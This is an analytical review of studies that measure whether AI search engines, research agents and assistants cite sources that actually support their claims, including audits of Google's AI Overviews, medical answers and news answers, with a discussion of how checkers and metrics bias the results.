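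| | Original | Deletion | Source text | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 7,926 | 4,912 | 5,678 | 6,284 |
| Text kept | 100% | 64% | 75% | 80% |
| Faulty answers, judged by Qwen2.5 32B | 94% | 54% | 62% | 65% |
| Faulty answers, judged by Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 65% | 69% | 71% |
| Faulty answers, judged by Gemma 2 27B | 99% | 95% | 96% | 98% |

Deletion removed the most faults and rewriting kept the most text, but neither result shows which repair is better. An empty answer would contain no unsupported claims, and text can count as kept without being useful. In one restaurant description, for example, the system replaced a claim about the atmosphere with a sentence about the menu being "too scattered and overwhelming", which counted as kept text. The researchers did not measure whether the repaired answers were complete, helpful or fluent.

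Many of the deleted claims may have been sound. Among the claims that the researchers could match to human annotations, the verifier flagged 86% of those that people had marked as unsupported, but people had marked only 40% of the claims it flagged. It flagged 37% of the claims, while the annotators marked 17%. The system also edited 83.5% of the 176 answers in which people had found no fault, and deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each edited answer. Some of these claims may have contained errors that the annotators missed. But if a system wrongly deleted "there are no data in severe kidney disease" from an answer about Orvelin, the repair could put a patient at risk.

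The results do not separate overgeneralised claims or lost hedges from inventions. Rewriting should have a clear advantage for the first two, because changing "reduces relapses" to "may reduce relapses" fixes the error and keeps the finding. But a rewrite can also overgeneralise or drop a hedge. The system rejected rewrites with numbers, dates or names that were not in the source, but only the verifier's second reading could catch a missing "may".

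### When a checker grades its own repairs

Qwen2.5 32B marked the claims for repair, approved the replacements and then served as one of the three judges, which is circular. If it wrongly labels a claim as unsupported, deleting the claim raises the score it gives the answer. If it misses an overstated claim, it will probably miss it again when it grades the result.

In the earlier example, 290 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and the checker flags 261 of these along with 71 supported ones. When the system deletes all 332, the answers lose those 71 supported claims and still contain 29 unsupported ones, which make up 4.3% of the remaining 668. If the same checker rechecks the remaining claims and gives the same verdicts, it will report that all of them are supported.

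A second checker with the same accuracy but unrelated errors would flag about 90 of the remaining claims, or 13.5%. That is too high, but the correction formula lowers it to 4.3%. The formula cannot correct the first checker's score, because the repair removed every claim that checker would flag, so its old error rates no longer apply.

The repair results are consistent with this kind of bias but do not prove it, because the judges also differed in strictness. Deletion reduced the share of faulty answers by 39 percentage points according to Qwen, 26 according to Llama and 4 according to Gemma. Gemma marked almost every answer as faulty, including 98% of the originals that people had marked as clean, so it could record little improvement. All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, which makes the ranking more trustworthy than the size of any improvement.

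Zhang and colleagues' study had a similar overlap, because DeepSeek V4 Flash was one of the 14 models under test and also identified the claims, judged the quotes and searched for missing evidence. A comparison with two other judges showed no sign that it favoured its own answers, but the researchers could not rule out an effect from its other roles.

A checker from another company is a useful safeguard, but it may share the first one's weaknesses. Chen and colleagues tested seven models from seven developers, and each missed about half or more of the dropped hedges on average. People therefore need to check a sample as well, without knowing which answers the system has repaired. The sample should include claims that the checker passed, because reviewing only flagged claims would never reveal the errors it missed. It should also include deleted claims, so that reviewers can count how many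 sound statements the repair removed.

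## What audits of AI search and research tools have found

For *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Recent audits cover far more widely used products, especially Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers at the top of its search results.

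### Oumi's audit of AI Overviews

The New York Times asked Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, to test the overviews. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes the method. The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of more than 4,000 hard factual questions with known answers. For each question:

1. An automated browser ran a Google search, expanded the overview and took a screenshot. If no overview appeared, the browser waited a minute and tried again, up to several times.
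2. A text-recognition model converted the screenshot to text.
3. The browser opened the cited pages and copied the fragments that the citations pointed to. Most of Google's citations link to a particular stretch of text on a page.
4. GPT-5 compared the overview's answer with the known one.
5. HallOumi++, a checking model that Oumi had built but not released, decided whether the cited fragments supported each claim.

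Oumi kept only overviews whose citations all pointed to fragments that the software could find. This left 1,609 overviews, which Gemini 3 wrote in early 2026. About 91% gave the correct answer, but only 630 (39%) were correct and had support for every claim. Another 842 (52%) were correct but made at least one unsupported claim. Webb calls only the 39% "trustworthy". By that definition, 61% were untrustworthy, although the article's title gives the figure as 50%.

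"Correct" covers only the answer to the question. If the question was when a museum opened, an overview that gave the right year would count as correct even if it added a wrong address.

The 1,609 overviews contained 4,876 claims, about three each, and the cited fragments supported 67% of those claims. The share of fully supported overviews is lower because a single unsupported claim fails an overview.

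Two of the wrong answers had different causes, a faulty source in one case and the model in the other. Google's overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in May 1986. Of the three pages cited, one gave no date, another was inexact, and the third, from Wikipedia, gave both years. The second overview stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but it linked to the Hall's website, which lists him as a member.

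### What the rise from 37% to 56% measures

Oumi also compared these overviews with ones generated by Gemini 2 in late 2025. The Times's article, which the Miami Herald reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that 37% of correct answers were "ungrounded" with Gemini 2 and 56% with Gemini 3. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* repeats these figures.

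In Oumi's chart, however, both percentages are out of all 158 questions for which Oumi had usable overviews from both models, including those a model got wrong. The last row below shows these percentages divided by the share of correct answers.

| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 11% | 6% |
| Correct, every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, at least one claim unsupported | 37% | 56% |
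| Correct answers with an unsupported claim, as a share of correct answers | 42% | 60% |

The mistake does not change the conclusion, because the rise in unsupported claims is about the same size either way. The number of questions matters more. Oumi's accuracy figures, 85% for Gemini 2 and 91% for Gemini 3, come from the 4,326 searches that both articles report, but the rise in unsupported claims comes from 158 questions. The rise is 19 points, with a rough 95% range of 8 to 30, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the 158 questions may not be typical, since both models were more accurate on them than on the full set.

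The Times also said that more than half of the accurate responses were ungrounded. This is true of the larger sample, in which 842 of the 1,472 correct overviews (57%) contained an unsupported claim.

### Google's objections and the audit's limits

A Google spokesperson told the Times that the study had "serious holes", saying that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. Google prefers Verified-SimpleQA, its own fact-checked selection of about a quarter of SimpleQA's questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about 3% of each other, and leaves readers to decide whether Oumi should have used Google's test set to evaluate a Google product.

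Wrong reference answers could distort the 91% figure but hardly affect the 67%, because HallOumi++ compared the claims with the cited text, not the reference answers. Webb's reply does not address the complaint about unrealistic questions. The Decoder notes that SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model had failed, so error rates on it should be higher than usual.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) audited more realistic questions, using 55,393 trending searches from March and April 2026. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the 98,020 claims in the overviews, a third of Oumi's rate. The easier questions may explain part of the gap, but the two audits also used different checkers.

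Oumi's use of fragments probably lowered its result too. If the linked fragment names a museum and the next paragraph gives its opening date, HallOumi++ would mark the date as unsupported, even though a reader who follows the link can find it. The quotes in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with clinical guidelines were often too short in the same way. Webb acknowledges that Gemini may have used other text on the cited pages, or sources that Google does not show.

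The published manual check of HallOumi++ covered only 25 accurate overviews. It found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. At the audit's average rates, 25 accurate overviews would contain about 75 claims, 24 of them unsupported. Even if HallOumi++ had made no mistakes on those 24, its true error rate on unsupported claims could still be as high as 12%.

Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells a platform for building models like HallOumi, and Webb's article invites readers to sign up. This does not make the figures wrong, but outsiders cannot repeat the audit with the same checker because HallOumi++ is unreleased.

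### Research agents

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers audited research agents, which run many searches and write long reports with citations. They tested 14 models on questions from two existing benchmarks.

The agents wrote in Markdown, a plain-text format that uses symbols to mark links and headings. A program, not a language model, extracted the citations. It recognised numbered references, footnotes and several kinds of link, merged duplicates, and split the text into sentences. It applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it in that passage. This makes the step repeatable, but it can be unfair when a citation covers only the last sentence, because the earlier sentences still count against the agent.

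Each pair of a sentence and a cited page then went through three tests:

- **Link Works:** the page opens.
- **Relevant Content:** a language model reads up to 5,000 characters of the page and decides whether it is on the same topic as the sentence.
- **Fact Check:** a language model compares the sentence's facts, numbers and dates with the page. The sentence passes if the page supports them or is consistent with them. It fails if the page contradicts them or does not contain them, or if the model is uncertain.

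The percentages for the three tests cover only the reports that contained valid citations.

| Model | Reports with valid citations | Link Works | Relevant Content | Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 97% | 84% | 54% |
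| Codex | 100% | 97% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 99% | 88% | 52% |
| Pixtral Large | 17% | 100% | 65% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 81% | 61% | 34% |
| OSS-120B | 40% | 84% | 69% | 24% |

Nearly all the commercial models' links worked, and most led to a page on the right topic, but the page often did not support the sentence that cited it. For GPT-5.4, at least 46% of the pairs had a relevant page but failed the Fact Check. A linked page being on the expected topic is therefore weak evidence that it supports the claim.

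Newer models sometimes scored lower than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points lower than Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points lower than GPT-5.2. Newer models have since replaced all four.

Each model may have answered only 30 questions, although the paper gives the number as 130. Every figure in the column for valid citations matches a whole number out of 30, and several match no whole number out of 130. If each model did answer only 30, Pixtral Large's 51% comes from five reports. Onweller and colleagues tuned the Fact Check by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand, but they do not report how often people agreed with it.

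### Do longer searches make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make. The table gives the Fact Check scores.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

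The abstract describes this as an average drop of about 42%, but the figure is in percentage points. GPT-5.4 dropped by 62 points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 22. Links kept working and pages stayed relevant at every limit. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the cause is information overload, meaning the models find good pages but mix up the facts as the number of pages grows. If so, blending would be more likely in long reports.

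The scoring could also cause some of the drop, because it checks each cited page separately and can fail a sentence that correctly combines two pages. Agents write more of these sentences in longer searches because they have more pages to combine. Longer searches may also turn up more obscure details, which are harder for a checker to find. The experiment cannot separate these effects from real mistakes.

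GPT-5.4's lowest score, 17%, also looks inconsistent with its result in the main test. There, the commercial models made 73 to 211 tool calls, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%, higher than at any limit of 10 or more calls. The 17% may be partly due to chance or the choice of questions, so the evidence that its score declines is stronger than the evidence for how much.

### Medical answers

*When fluency outpaces provenance* (Peng and Feng, 2026) describes SourceCheckup, a 2025 test of whether the sources that language models cite support the medical statements in their answers. Valid links did not guarantee full support, even when the model had retrieved its sources.

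*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) is a newer audit that applies the same question to Google. In September 2026, the researchers searched for 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations with doctors' criteria for scoring each answer. Google produced an overview for 96.4% of the questions. The researchers sorted the 24,060 statements in these overviews as follows.

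| Type of statement | Share |
|---|---|
| Cited, and a cited page supports it | 24% |
| Cited, and no cited page supports it | 27% |
| Cited, but at least one page was unreadable and the others do not support it | 11% |
| Factual, with no citation | 21% |
| Headings and conversational text | 18% |

In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head. The overview's advice to keep the child awake did not appear on any of the cited pages.

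The checker, the public version of HallOumi, found support for 47.1% of the statements in the first two rows. It was stricter than people, who found support for 67 of a sample of 100 statements, compared with HallOumi's 54. They disagreed on 19 statements, and in 16 of those only the people found support. Correcting for these errors raises the estimate to 56.7%, with a wide 95% range of 45 to 69% because the sample was so small. HallOumi++, a later version, may be more accurate, but this result is a reason to want a larger check of Oumi's figures too.

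GPT-4.1 also graded the overviews against the doctors' criteria. The scores for accuracy and completeness were almost uncorrelated (0.01) with how well the citations supported the overview. Overviews without citations scored 40%, and those with citations scored 39%.

Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may answer mostly from its training and look for matching citations afterwards, but they cannot test this. The accuracy and support measures also differ, because a support check cannot detect missing content, which accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost. Errors in both automated graders would further weaken any relationship between the two measures.

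For 2,065 of the overviews, the doctors had named a specific false or potentially harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of these overviews, 22.2% made such a claim. Agnoli and colleagues did not report whether the cited pages supported those claims, so the harmful advice could have come from the model or from a bad source.

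### News answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, used journalists instead of automated checkers to rate answers. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asking each assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The journalists rated 2,709 answers on five criteria without knowing which assistant had written each one. They counted an issue as "significant" if it had a material effect, such as an error that could mislead the reader.

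| Criterion | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Sourcing: do the assistant's sources support its claims? | 31% |
| Accuracy, including direct quotes | 20% |
| Context: does the answer give a non-expert enough to understand it? | 14% |
| Opinion and fact: does the answer keep them apart? | 6% |
| Editorialising: does the answer attribute added opinions to the broadcaster? | 6% |
| At least one of these | 45% |

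The editorialising figure covers only the 2,221 answers that referred to the broadcaster's reporting. Gemini accounted for much of the sourcing problem, with significant issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 18% for the other three assistants combined. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers.

In several of the journalists' examples, the answer distorts a real source. One article reported that researchers had recorded 219 weather disasters in 2024, had enough information to study 29, and found that climate change had intensified 25 of those 29. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of "the 219 analyzed extreme weather events". Both numbers are in the article, but the answer makes the share look like 11% instead of 86%.

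Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history, but this was the view of a politician interviewed in its source. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants often blended articles from different dates into one misleading account.

The results depend partly on who did the rating. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% between broadcasters. Differences in language, available sources and how strictly each broadcaster rated the answers could explain some of this range. The request to use the broadcaster's reporting may also have raised the error rate. Gemini often wrote phrases such as "according to" the broadcaster without a matching link, and the EBU and BBC acknowledge that the request may have prompted this. Broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, because they want AI companies to give them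 more control over their content, and some are suing OpenAI.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. The share of its own answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in that test to 37% in the second. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the first test used paid versions of most of the assistants, which may have made the improvement look smaller, and the second was less likely to include fast-moving stories, which may have made it look larger.

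No later round seems to have appeared. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page by the participating broadcaster DW, describes a search for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still gave the 2025 figures, although the assistants had changed a great deal since then.

### Separating distortion from missing or wrong sources

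A claim can fail an audit because it has no citation, the link is dead, the cited page is about something else, or the answer misstates what the page says. Only the last is a distortion, and the audits differ in how clearly they separate it from the other failures.

The EBU and BBC come closest to counting how often answers distort their sources. When an answer with an accuracy problem cited a broadcaster's reporting, journalists recorded whether the answer had reproduced that reporting wrongly. Of the answers that referred to a broadcaster's content, 15% significantly misrepresented it. This figure includes altered quotes and wrong numbers but misses some distortions. The report classes the weather example, for instance, as a problem of context, not accuracy.

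Onweller and colleagues separate dead links and irrelevant pages from unsupported facts. But a sentence that fails only their Fact Check may be invented, distorted, or correct but cited to the wrong page on the right topic. Agnoli and colleagues count uncited statements and unreadable pages separately, and group all other unsupported statements together.

None of these audits reports a separate rate for overgeneralisation, certainty distortion or blending. HallOumi++ could have provided more detail, because its labels include "inferred" and "embellishment", but Oumi reduced them to supported and unsupported in its published results.

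### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

| Audit | Unit judged | Checker | Meaning of "supported" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, four search engines, 2023 | Sentence | People | The citations fully support the sentence | 51.5% supported |
| Webb, AI Overviews, early 2026 | Claim and whole overview | HallOumi++, with GPT-5 for correctness | The cited fragments support the claim | 67% of claims supported; 39% of overviews correct with every claim supported |
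| *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, spring 2026 | Claim | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | The cited pages support the claim | 89% supported |
| Agnoli and colleagues, medical AI Overviews, September 2026 | Cited statement | HallOumi | At least one cited page supports the statement | 47% supported, or 57% after correction |
| Onweller and colleagues, research agents, 2026 | Sentence paired with one cited page | A language model | The page supports the facts or is consistent with them | 24 to 77% supported, depending on the model |
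| EBU and BBC, news assistants, 2025 | Whole answer | Journalists | No significant problem with sourcing | 31% had a significant problem |

Three of these audits examined Google's AI Overviews within about eight months of each other, and their results for single claims or statements range from 47% to 89%. The audits used different questions and checkers, and the checkers read different amounts of text, so the range does not show that Google's citations became worse. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their harder questions explain the low result, but complexity alone is unlikely to account for a gap of more than 40 points, because the support rate in their audit fell only from 52% for the least complex questions to 46% for the most complex.

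How an audit treats missing citations can also change its result. Liu and colleagues counted a sentence as unsupported if it lacked a citation, but Agnoli and colleagues left uncited statements out of their 47% support rate. The rate would have been 33% if they had counted uncited factual statements as failures.

Results also depend on whether an audit scores whole answers or individual claims, as Oumi's two results from the same overviews show. News answers contain many claims, so an assistant could have a significant sourcing problem in 31% of its answers even if its sources supported well over 69% of its claims.

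Comparisons within one audit are safer than comparisons between audits, because the questions and the checker stay the same. Onweller and colleagues' results are reasonable evidence that Claude Opus 4.5 cited its sources more accurately than GPT-5 Mini in that test. They cannot show whether either model did better than Google's overviews, which were tested on different questions with a different checker.
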